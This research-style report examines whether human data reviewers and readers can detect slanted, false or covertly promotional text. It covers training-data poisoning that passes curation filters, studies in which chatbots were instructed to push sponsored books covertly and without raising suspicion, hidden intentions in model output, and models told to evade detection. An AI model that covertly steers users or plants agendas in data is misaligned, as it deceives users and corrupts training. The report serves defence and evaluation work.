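# Can human data reviewers notice fluent, plausible training examples with an agenda?

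## What data reviewers do and what an agenda looks like in a text

Data reviewers read text before a large language model learns from it, and they accept, correct or reject each example. Some are crowdworkers paid by the task, some are trained annotators, and some are experts in law, medicine or another field. Developers rely on them to remove errors, gibberish and harmful material. Sometimes developers also expect them to catch a subtler problem, the slanted example, which is a fluent, plausible text that someone wrote or chose to push a view, a product or a false belief without saying so.

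How often reviewers notice slanted examples depends heavily on their working conditions, starting with whether a person reads the text.

### Where people read and where they do not

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then uses far less data, consisting of sample questions with good answers and preference comparisons, in which someone marks the better of two answers.

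Almost nobody reads pretraining text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text for its model Claude Opus 5. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it all once would take about 250,000 people a full working year.

Developers therefore filter by machine. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from 245 billion web pages, cut them to 97 billion by deleting exact duplicates, and used rules and trained classifiers to decide what to keep. People wrote the grading instructions for a language model and hand-picked a small set of test pages. The language model graded several hundred thousand documents, and a small classifier learned from those grades to score the rest. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports a similar process for the web part of a 20.7-trillion-token corpus,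 with blocked web addresses, a classifier for prohibited content and fine-tuned models that grade quality.

These filters mostly respond to form. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested them with the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds web crawlers plausible material with deliberate errors. Although 66.5% of its code samples contained fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic, 93.6% of the samples passed a public curation pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real source code. For pages from tools that trap crawlers in endless generated text, adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share that survived from 16.4% to 91.9%. Broken code differs from political slant, but a well-formed page with an agenda would presumably pass for the same reason.

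At the fine-tuning stage, people do read the data, some of them closely. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, describe seven experts who spent about a year producing some 2,800 sample answers and 5,400 preference pairs grounded in Islamic ethical and legal traditions. The experts put questions to several models and marked each reply great, acceptable or unacceptable. Where at least one reply was unacceptable, they wrote a better answer, edited an existing one or adapted outside sources. Domain experts then compared models blind on 150 new questions. They preferred the model trained on the sample answers in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%, so a few thousand examples can visibly change a model's stance. This dataset is not slanted in the sense used here, because its makers state their framework openly. If they had kept it quiet,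 the same methods would have produced well-made slanted examples.

Preference comparisons usually involve more people and less time per item. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for about 40,000 comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. Models also do some of the reading at this stage. Anthropic sampled several tens of thousands of transcripts of Sonnet 5's behaviour during training and had other Claude models summarise them.

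In some review work, a machine makes the first attempt and a person checks it. The person can undercorrect, leaving a mistake in place, or overcorrect, changing something that was right. These terms come from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025).

### The usual quality controls

Most projects begin with a codebook of written definitions and examples that tell annotators what to label. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reports that codebooks for experts can run to many pages, while those for crowdworkers often fit on the screen beside the task. Reviewers have little reason to look for anything the codebook leaves out. Reflection AI asks its annotators to rate answers on safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. Correctness and coverage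 come closest to checking for slant, but none of the nine measures whether an answer treats a dispute fairly. The nine ratings also reflected one dominant "quality" factor, which correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, so a slanted answer that reads well might score well on all of them.

A second safeguard is gold items, which have known answers and are mixed into the ordinary work to train or score reviewers. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends that they make up at least 5% of the work and look like the other items. For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset on propaganda, sentiment and emotion, the organisers added 100 known texts to each round and discarded all the work of any annotator who scored below 70%. This catches careless annotators, but it measures whether they notice slant only if some of the gold items are slanted.

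Projects also have several people label each item, then take a majority vote or an average. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the item if even those were far apart. Reflection AI collects five and averages the three closest to each other. This is a sound way to reduce random error, but it can backfire when an answer is slanted. If one annotator in five notices that the answer has left out half the argument and marks it down, the rule discards her judgment as an outlier.

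Projects also differ in what reviewers may consult. Wang and colleagues encouraged web searches and prohibited language-model tools, whereas the team behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) supported its human annotators with external tools and leading language models. Outsiders often cannot find out how a given project prepared its reviewers. In an audit of 2,667 annotation tasks from language-technology papers, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, found that 18.7% reported whether annotators had training and 34.1% reported on the release of guidelines. (Projects may of course train people and not mention it.)

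### One answer, slanted four ways

Take an invented training question. A resident writes that the council wants to charge for parking in the town centre, and asks what to know before the public meeting. A neutral answer might run:

> The council proposes to charge £1.50 an hour for the 240 spaces on Mill Street, which are free today. Supporters expect spaces to open up faster and the charge to raise about £300,000 a year, which the council has promised to the bus service. Many shopkeepers object because they fear that customers will drive to the retail park instead. Carrow, the next town, introduced a similar charge in 2023, and its number of shops has barely changed since.

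The last sentence could instead make a false claim: "Carrow introduced a similar charge in 2023 and lost a third of its shops within two years." The new sentence sounds likely and is as fluent as the old one, so careful reading alone will not expose it. The reviewer has to know Carrow or look it up. A reviewer with no time or permission to search can only judge whether the claim sounds likely.

**Loaded wording** can slant the same facts: "The council wants to slap a £1.50-an-hour parking tax on Mill Street. Supporters claim that the money would help the buses. Shopkeepers warn that customers will flee to the retail park." A fact-checker would find little to correct. The slant comes from "slap", "tax" and "flee", and from saying that supporters "claim" while shopkeepers "warn". To notice it, a reviewer needs to pay attention and have a codebook that counts wording as a fault. The reviewer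 may also need some distance from the dispute, since someone who dislikes the charge could read "tax" as plain description.

A text can serve an agenda by leaving out one side. Without the sentences about supporters and Carrow, the example reports only that the council proposes a charge and many shopkeepers object. This is true and mild in tone, so reading it closely does not help much. The reviewer must already know that the other side has a case, stop to ask what it would say, or find a second source. Even then, the omission is hard to judge, because every short answer leaves something out.

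**Undisclosed advertising.** Another version keeps the neutral answer and adds, "If the charge goes ahead, the Parkova app is the easiest way to pay, and it warns you before your time runs out." An attentive reviewer may wonder why a brand appears in an answer about a public meeting, but the tip is relevant and could be true. To tell whether it is an advertisement or a helpful detail, the reviewer would need to know who supplied and paid for the example, or see that the same app appears in forty other answers.

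Real slant often mixes these forms and takes others. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) sort what they call hidden intentions in model output into ten categories. Commercial manipulation, political manipulation and disinformation match the parking examples fairly well. Others include strategic vagueness, unearned authority ("as a legal expert") and a made-up consensus ("most people think"). They wrote prompts likely to bring out each category and tried three public models per category. Every model produced at least one instance. This result does not measure how common the behaviour is, but it matters for training data because developers now train on a good deal of text written by other models.

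### Slant that no single answer contains

All four parking answers have item-level slant, meaning that a reviewer could in principle find the fault by examining one example, with outside help where necessary. With dataset-level slant, each example is acceptable alone, but the set as a whole favours one side.

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 answers about parking charges. Each presents both sides accurately, but has to end with one side's argument, and 600 end with the opponents'. A reviewer who receives 20 of these answers will see about 12 that end with the opponents' argument. A quarter of all batches of 20 from a balanced set would contain 12 or more, so she can learn almost nothing from her batch about whether the set is balanced. A count over all 1,000 would reveal the imbalance, because 600 is more than six standard deviations from the 500 expected in a balanced set. The reviewer's skill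 makes little difference, because she needs a view of the whole set and someone has to decide in advance what to count. Reflection AI's topic and format labels for its web documents provide a view of the whole set, but they don't record which side of a dispute a document takes.

The choice of questions, writers or sources can slant a dataset. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling firm Surge AI, that listed sites for gig workers to use and sites to avoid while they helped improve Claude's answers. Such a list could slant a dataset even if no single answer were objectionable, and a worker who followed it would have nothing to report. There may also be ordinary reasons for such a list, such as reliability or licensing.

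### Measuring how well reviewers do

The hit rate is the share of slanted or false items that reviewers flag. The false alarm rate is the share of clean items that they flag. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with picking out faint signals, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination, d', and a measure of response bias, c:

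d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the model behind the formulas, each text arouses some degree of suspicion. Suspicion levels for clean texts scatter around one average and those for slanted texts around a higher one, with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d'. The reader flags any text whose suspicion level exceeds a personal cutoff, and c measures how far that cutoff lies from the midpoint between the averages.

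A reviewer who flags 70% of slanted items and 20% of clean ones has z values of 0.524 and −0.842, which give a d' of about 1.37 and a c of about 0.16. This d' indicates a moderate ability to tell slanted items from clean ones, where zero would mean no ability, and the small positive c indicates a slight reluctance to flag. A colleague who flags 30% of slanted items and 3% of clean ones has nearly the same d', 1.36, but a c of 1.20. She distinguishes the items about equally well but is much more reluctant to flag them. In a study that reported only hit rates, the first reviewer would look far more skilled than the second, and a warning that merely made people more suspicious would appear to improve their skill.

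The difference also affects whether a majority vote improves detection. If five reviewers like the first one vote independently, the majority flags 84% of slanted items and 6% of clean ones. Under the same conditions, five like the second flag only 16% of slanted items, fewer than any of them would catch alone. Real reviewers share blind spots, so the gain in the first case is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

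Prevalence is the share of all items that are slanted or false. It is not used to calculate d' or c, but it strongly affects precision, the share of flagged items that are slanted or false.

All of this requires knowing which items are slanted. When nobody knows, projects use inter-annotator agreement instead, which measures how consistently independent annotators give the same label, corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 50 of 1,000 items and have only 10 flagged items in common. They agree on 92% of all items, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is about 0.16. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement), and it handles missing labels and more than two annotators. Gamma suits tasks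 in which annotators mark stretches of text, because it compares the positions of the marks as well as their labels.

High agreement shows that annotators apply a scheme consistently. Klie and colleagues stress that it does not show that the labels are right or that the scheme captures what it should. For example, five reviewers would agree perfectly if they all missed the same omission.

### False, machine-written or steering

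Research on misleading text often fails to separate whether a text is false, whether a machine wrote it, and whether it is meant to steer the reader. The parking answers show that these are different questions. Only the Carrow sentence is false, but the loaded and one-sided answers still steer the reader. An honest mistake about the number of parking spaces would also be false, though it wouldn't be meant to steer anyone.

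Machine authorship is also separate from slant, since a person could have written any of the four slanted answers and a model could have written the neutral one. In preference data, machine authorship may not even distinguish one answer from another. Every answer that annotators compared for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, came from one of 17 language models. An experiment in which readers fail to recognise machine-written news is therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers would notice slant, unless the machine-written items were also false or one-sided.

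Steering is the hardest of the three to judge because it depends partly on why someone wrote or chose the example, and reviewers see only the text. Srivastav and colleagues note that the same patterns can arise from deliberate tampering or as a side effect of ordinary training. A reviewer can report that an answer omits the supporters' case or names a product for no clear reason, but can rarely tell from the text alone whether anyone intended this.

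## Readers told to look for false or machine-written text

Most experiments on misleading text give readers two advantages that a data reviewer may lack: they are warned that some items may be false or machine-written, and such items are common, often half of the total. With these advantages, ordinary readers can usually tell false news from true news to a useful degree, but most do little better than guess when they try to tell machine writing from human writing.

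### Telling true from false

The largest body of evidence concerns news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 effects from 67 articles, in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. In nearly all cases, fact-checkers had already identified the false items. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the unweighted average was 0.60 for true items and 0.36 for false ones. Ratings were therefore 0.40 too low for true items and 0.36 too high for false ones, so people erred slightly toward doubt. The weighted estimates, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), were 1.12 for the gap between ratings of true and false items, which Pfänder and Altay call discernment, and 0.32 for the lean toward doubt.

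Cohen's d is related to d', but it compares average ratings, while d' compares decisions to flag. As a rough translation, a reader with a d' of 1.12 and no response bias would flag 71% of false items and 29% of true ones. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 effects. However, 12% of the 42,074 people whose individual ratings Pfänder and Altay could analyse rated the false news as more accurate.

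Participants' politics affected how much they doubted headlines but had no detectable effect on how well they told true from false. In 14 of the articles, researchers compared headlines that suited a participant's politics with headlines that did not. The lean toward doubt was 0.78 standard deviations greater for headlines that did not suit the participant's politics, including true ones. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in the cutoff for judging a headline false. A data reviewer with the same bias would flag too many clean examples from the other political side and let through more slanted ones from her own. A majority vote would not correct this if most of the project's reviewers shared her politics.

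Most of that evidence concerns false news written by people. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, tested whether machine authorship makes a difference. They showed 27,000 people in 27 European countries eight headlines about the war in Ukraine, four written by people and four generated by AI, with two false headlines in each group. Participants rated real headlines as mostly or completely real 57% of the time and fake ones 34% of the time. Counting every other rating as a flag, the hit rate was 66% and the false alarm rate 43%, a good deal weaker than the average in the meta-analysis. Participants rated AI and human headlines as real at similar rates, 47% and 44%. Those with more education or higher scores on a test of reflective thinking separated real from fake more clearly, but they also responded much the same to human and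 AI headlines.

Participants did better in a study that used fragments of news text instead of headlines. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, collected 2,438 judgments from 504 people. The machine-made fragments came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral. Participants used one slider to rate whether a fragment was real or fake and another to rate whether a person or a machine had written it. They were right about the truth of 75.1% of the machine-made fakes and 65.8% of the machine-made true items, which gives a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 34%.

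Judgments that took longer than 34 seconds were right about whether a text was true 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster ones. This does not show that requiring reviewers to spend more time would help, because participants set their own pace and careful people may simply take longer. Participants who said they knew a lot about fake news were somewhat more suspicious but hardly more accurate.

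### Why these rates are an upper guide

Reviewers looking for slanted training examples would probably do worse than this, partly because of where the false items came from. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis took them from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Pfänder and Altay excluded studies in which researchers had invented false news or altered true news, apart from three in which AI systems or journalists wrote the false items. A story usually reaches a fact-checker because it has spread widely or because someone already finds it suspicious. False news also tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news. These traits help readers spot it, and someone writing a plausible training example with an agenda would try to avoid them.

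Three of the articles instead used headlines collected from news outlets as they appeared, which participants and fact-checkers (or, in one case, the researchers) rated soon afterwards. Across 53 effects and 10,170 Americans, discernment was lower than the overall average, and participants leaned toward belief, whereas the overall lean was toward doubt. A data reviewer is in much the same position, because she usually sees an example before anyone has checked it.

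Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) used items closer to slanted training examples in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ten real South African news articles to spread disinformation about each article's central figure while keeping the tone and length. In one of the originals, a police commissioner accused senior officials of links to organised crime. GPT-4o toned down the opening, changing "dropped a bombshell" to "made controversial claims", and added unnamed insiders who put his accusation down to a personal grudge.

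The 89 participants rated all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The average errors that Schlippe and colleagues report imply a mean rating of 3.38 for the fakes and 3.26 for the originals, so participants found the fakes slightly more believable. The researchers conclude that people were better at recognising true news than fake news, but a general tendency to believe articles would produce the same pattern. South African participants rated both kinds of article higher than other nationalities did, which made them seem better at judging the originals and worse at judging the fakes.

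The study is small, and about two-thirds of the participants were between 18 and 24, so it cannot establish a reliable detection rate. But it suggests that people who can spot widely shared fake news may not be able to spot a real article that someone has carefully altered.

Even GPT-4o's rewrites contained invented facts. None of these experiments tested text that was accurate but one-sided, like the parking answer that left out the supporters' case. Their scoring would count that answer as true, and a participant who flagged it would be wrong. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether reviewers can spot loaded wording or omission, even reviewers who score well on them.

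Pfänder and Altay point out that asking people to rate accuracy may make them pay more attention to it than they otherwise would. A reviewer rating an answer for clarity and tone is not prompted to consider accuracy.

### Telling human from machine

Early experiments on authorship used much weaker models than today's. Clark and colleagues (2021) had 780 crowdworkers judge stories, news articles and recipes, some written by people and some by GPT-2 or GPT-3. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 58%, according to the survey of earlier work in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025). *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that untrained readers could not distinguish GPT-3's output from human writing, and that training raised their accuracy only to about 55%.

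Spitale and colleagues (2023) asked 697 people whether tweets were true and whether GPT-3 or real Twitter users had written them. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025), participants could not tell which tweets GPT-3 had written, but they recognised false tweets well, with average scores of 0.92 for those by people and 0.89 for those by GPT-3.

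ChatGPT 3.5 was a little easier to recognise, at least for young Americans. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (2024), Chein, Martinez and Barone gave 96 short texts to participants aged 18 to 34. ChatGPT had written half, and the rest came from news organisations, scientific journals and blogs. Participants correctly classified 57% of the texts (61% of the human ones and 53% of the machine ones). The average d' was only 0.40, but the best tenth of participants were right more than 70% of the time. Accuracy was higher for general news (60%) than for science (54%), perhaps because the participants knew what ordinary news sounds like.

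The same participants saw pairs of social media comments, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and picked the human comment 78% of the time. Choosing between two texts is easier than judging one alone, but under the standard signal detection model, a d' of 0.40 would give only about 61% correct in a paired choice. The comments therefore probably contained clearer clues.

Product reviews are closer to undisclosed advertising. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 British adults to imagine that they worked in quality assurance at Amazon and had to pick out fake reviews. Amazon customers had written half of the 50 reviews, and ChatGPT o1 had written the rest, with instructions to vary the length, keep a casual tone and include some typing mistakes. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, though their average confidence was 67 out of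 100. They flagged 35.8% of the machine-written reviews and 34.2% of the human ones, so the reviews they flagged were barely more likely to be machine-written than the ones they didn't.

In this study, however, "fake" meant machine-written, so a glowing review that a seller had paid a customer to write would have counted as real. The result shows that people could not recognise o1's imitation of customers, but it does not show whether they could detect a motive to sell.

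Knowing a subject does not seem to help readers much in telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, many of which tested professionals. Oral surgeons correctly classified 54% of manuscripts in their own field, and members of a medical school's admissions committee correctly classified 56% of personal statements. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, Ramos found only two that were clearly above chance.

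That count understates how well readers did. Ramos based each margin of error on the number of readers, regardless of how many texts they judged, so a study with two readers could not count as better than chance even if both were always right. Two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy programme identified machine-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result is not among the two successes.

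In one of the successes, a study of 21 women who chatted with either a person or an AI system, accuracy was 85% when they knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% when they did not. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few participants, but the study suggests that results from warned readers may not apply to people who have no reason to be suspicious.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) draws the boldest negative conclusion, that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news. It reports 2,318 judgments of news text, with the machine-written items generated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral. The average rating for each model's text was near the midpoint between "machine" and "human", so participants did not generally recognise it as machine-written. But about 98% of the items were machine-written, which leaves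 too little human text to show that participants could not distinguish the two.

If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 of them concerned human writing. The paper reports a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between the ratings of human and machine text, but that figure matches the paper's test statistic only if the two groups were the same size. With groups of 46 and 2,272, the same statistic corresponds to a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.42. The data are therefore compatible both with no ability to tell human from machine text and with the modest ability that Chein and colleagues measured.

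Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile. It states that 1,054 people each rated at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments. It also reports a correlation of 0.29 between familiarity with fake news and accuracy about truth, while *Interrupting the Chain*, which used the same testing platform, reports correlations with accuracy below 0.12. The finding that accuracy declined after about 30 items comes from the same data. Meng and colleagues used equal numbers of human and machine texts, and their result is much better evidence that ordinary readers can fail completely.

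### Readers who write with language models

Some people can reliably identify machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers, magazines and a news agency, and a model wrote the other half to match their titles, subtitles and lengths. Four of the freelancers never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labelled 57% of GPT-4o's articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written. A fifth freelancer, who edited machine-written text every day, made almost no mistakes.

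Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all of them did well. On the first 60 articles, the five frequent users flagged on average 93% of the machine-written articles and 3% of the human ones, without being trained for the task or told which answers were wrong. The researchers chose the last four for their background before seeing any of their results, so luck is a less likely explanation, but five people are still very few.

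The table compares these rates with those from the earlier experiments. The d' value for Chein and colleagues is the average over participants that they reported. The other d' values are calculated from the two rates in each row.

| Study | What readers judged | False or machine-written items flagged | True or human-written items flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stefkovics and Gere | Truth of war headlines | 66% | 43% | 0.59 |
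| Loth and colleagues, *Interrupting the Chain* | Truth of machine-made news | 75% | 34% | 1.08 |
| Chein and colleagues | Authorship, ChatGPT 3.5 | 53% | 39% | 0.40 |
| Meng and colleagues | Authorship, ChatGPT o1 | 36% | 34% | 0.04 |
| Russell and colleagues, four other freelancers | Authorship, GPT-4o | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Russell and colleagues, five frequent users | Authorship, GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

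The five frequent users then read 240 more articles. The machine-written half came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing, and from o1-pro. For the last 30 of these, o1-pro was told to avoid the clues the readers had described. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five readers was wrong once.

The readers explained each verdict in writing, and 53% of the explanations mentioned vocabulary. They knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed repeated sentence patterns ("not only … but also"), lists of exactly three things, faultless grammar, and quotations in which every expert spoke the same way. One reader paid attention to names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The less experienced freelancers tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone, so they flagged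 a lot of human writing as machine-written.

These clues concern style and originality far more than fairness. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy, because their readers did not seem to rely on it much. A well-written article that gave only one side of a dispute could pass as human-written.

Meng and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between familiarity with language models and accuracy. This may be because their machine-written reviews averaged 66 words and contained deliberate mistakes, and so gave experienced readers few clues. Meng and colleagues also asked about use of language models in general, whereas Russell and colleagues' successful readers used them specifically to write and edit.

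People who study or work with language models have had similar results. In a study by Wang, Xing and colleagues, 19 such annotators distinguished human text from text by GPT-4o, Qwen, Llama 3 and other models with an average accuracy of 87.6% across nine languages. They usually compared a human text with a machine text on the same subject. But one annotator who judged single Arabic tweets was right only 50.1% of the time, and another who judged single summaries of Russian academic papers was right 80% of the time.

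### Whether the clues survive newer models

A reader who can detect one model's writing may miss another's. One of Russell and colleagues' five readers caught at least 87% of the articles in each batch by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, which often used contractions and slang that this reader took as signs of a human author. When o1-pro was instructed to avoid the known clues, the same reader caught none of its articles. The majority vote stayed accurate because the other readers looked for different clues, such as how an article flowed or how its quotations sounded. The instructions also made vocabulary a less useful clue. Readers cited it in 57% of correct explanations for ordinary o1-pro articles and in 42% for the disguised ones.

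Software can still detect text written by current models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested language models as detectors on 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and flagged almost no human-written ones. In a separate test with stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Claude Opus 5.5 named the company whose model wrote the text correctly 98% of the time.

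The detecting models also explained their verdicts, citing features that earlier studies of AI writing had described. A practised reader could therefore plausibly still recognise much of today's machine writing. But a pattern that Gemini 4 can detect may be too faint for a person, and the newest model in Russell and colleagues' tests of people was o1-pro. It is unknown whether frequent users would still be nearly always right.

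A data project would have little reason to pay people to check authorship, because a model can do it for much less. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol at $27. Russell and colleagues paid people $2 per judgment, so five judgments on each of 1,000 articles would cost $10,000.

### Why machine authorship does not reveal an agenda

Even if a reviewer could identify every machine-written example, that would reveal little about whether any of them had an agenda, as an experiment by Williams and colleagues shows. To test whether language models could produce convincing material for an election disinformation campaign, they had people and 13 models write news openings, social media profiles, posts and replies for fictitious campaigns. These included an accusation that a member of parliament had misused campaign funds and a claim that the date of local elections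 in London had changed. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

The 2,340 participants then judged whether a person or a model had written each item. For nine of the 13 models, they judged more than half of the items to be human-written, including 62% for Llama 3. Even a participant who judged every item correctly would have passed the human-written items, which were equal in number to the machine-written ones and served the same campaigns.

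Flagging machine-written text would also catch legitimate training data, much of which is synthetic, including all the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference. Developers also use distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. Desai and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why detectors usually mistook text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's. If 1% of the examples in a dataset are slanted, and slant is equally common in human and machine writing, then 1% of the machine-written examples are slanted too. A reviewer who flagged all the machine-written examples would have a large pile to check, and slanted examples would be no more common in it than in the whole dataset. Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote an example would help only if slant were more common in one kind of writing, and a reviewer would first have to find out whether it was.

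Readers may unknowingly confuse whether a text is false with whether a machine wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain*, participants correctly identified the origin of 58.6% of the machine-made fakes but only 44.6% of the machine-made true items. One explanation is that they suspected a machine when a text seemed false and assumed a human author when it seemed true. A reviewer with this habit might trust slanted text that sounded human and spend her time on clean answers that sounded like a chatbot.

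Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose, meaning its wording, from its ideas, meaning what its author decided to say, including the claims and how to organise them. This distinction helps to explain why authorship is a poor guide to whether a text has an agenda. Someone who wants to turn readers against the parking charge can decide what to leave out and have a model write the answer. A prose detector would correctly classify the text as machine-written, and an idea detector might correctly attribute its ideas to a human. The results would be the same for a resident who had asked a model to polish a fair summary of the dispute.

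## Readers who are not told that a text is trying to steer them

People who read persuasive text without a warning usually don't notice its bias. In most of the experiments that show this, researchers had instructed a language model to promote certain books, work brands into its answers or argue for one side. The participants were shopping, chatting or writing, and most heard nothing about bias until a question at the end. A data reviewer who is asked only to judge whether an answer is helpful and clear is in a similar position.

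### A bookshop with secret sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the most detailed of these experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book, which they expected to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The system secretly picked a random fifth of the books each participant saw to treat as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

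The experiment had five conditions. One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot, which showed five books per request with the sponsored one first. In the placement condition, the chatbot used the catalogue's own neutral descriptions. In the condition this report calls open persuasion, the model had instructions to push the sponsored book hard without admitting it. In the subtle persuasion condition, the model also had instructions to avoid raising suspicion. In the labelled condition, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted product had a "Sponsored" label. Each chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro.

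Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants who used the search page did so 22.4% of the time, and those who met open persuasion 61.2% of the time. Position alone had little effect, as the placement group chose sponsored books 26.8% of the time, not reliably more than the search group. With subtle persuasion, the rate was still 40.7%. With labels and a warning, it was 55.5%, which was not statistically significantly different from the rate with open persuasion. The five models had similar effects.

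Under open persuasion, the models' descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books, and contained superlatives or emotional wording 96 percentage points more often. The models attached caveats and warnings to the other books 55 points more often. They rarely gave demonstrably false praise. They more often made plausible claims about a book's reception that the catalogue did not support, which a reviewer would have been able to check by looking things up. Under subtle persuasion, the gap in length shrank to 29 words and most of the other differences narrowed.

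Participants were more likely to choose the sponsored book when the model hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. Praise for the sponsored book had no measurable link with their choices, perhaps because nearly every sponsored description contained it. These are correlations, because the models picked their own techniques in each conversation, but they suggest that a reviewer who looks only for gushing praise could miss much of what steers readers, which is how an answer treats the options it does not recommend.

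### Noticing the bias and naming the product

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who reported bias then saw a list of every book from their session and marked the ones the system had seemed to favour. Salvi and colleagues' detection score is the share of a participant's marked books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero, and someone who marked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%.

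The table separates the two steps that the score combines.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Share of marked books that were sponsored, among those who noticed | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |
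| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |

The score is an average of individual scores and works more like precision, although Salvi and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of participants who identified the promoted products. It does not penalise omissions, so a participant who saw four sponsored books and marked only one of them would score 100%.

The scores are low mainly because few people noticed anything. Only 22.3% reported bias under open persuasion and 14.6% under subtle persuasion, but most of the books they marked were sponsored. The people who noticed may have been the most attentive, or may have had the most blatant conversations, so the rest might not have found the sponsored books even if someone had told them to look.

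Some reports of bias probably reflected general suspicion. In the placement condition, 10.7% of shoppers reported bias although the descriptions were neutral. If we treat that figure as a false alarm rate (a rough one, since the sponsored book came first), d' is about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.2 for subtle persuasion. Warned readers in *Interrupting the Chain* had a d' of about 1.1 when they judged whether news was true. The response bias, c, is at least 1 in both persuasion conditions, so the shoppers were very reluctant to report bias.

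### What the label changed

Only participants in the labelled condition knew in advance about the promotion. They were the most likely to notice it, but 60% of them still said they had seen no bias.

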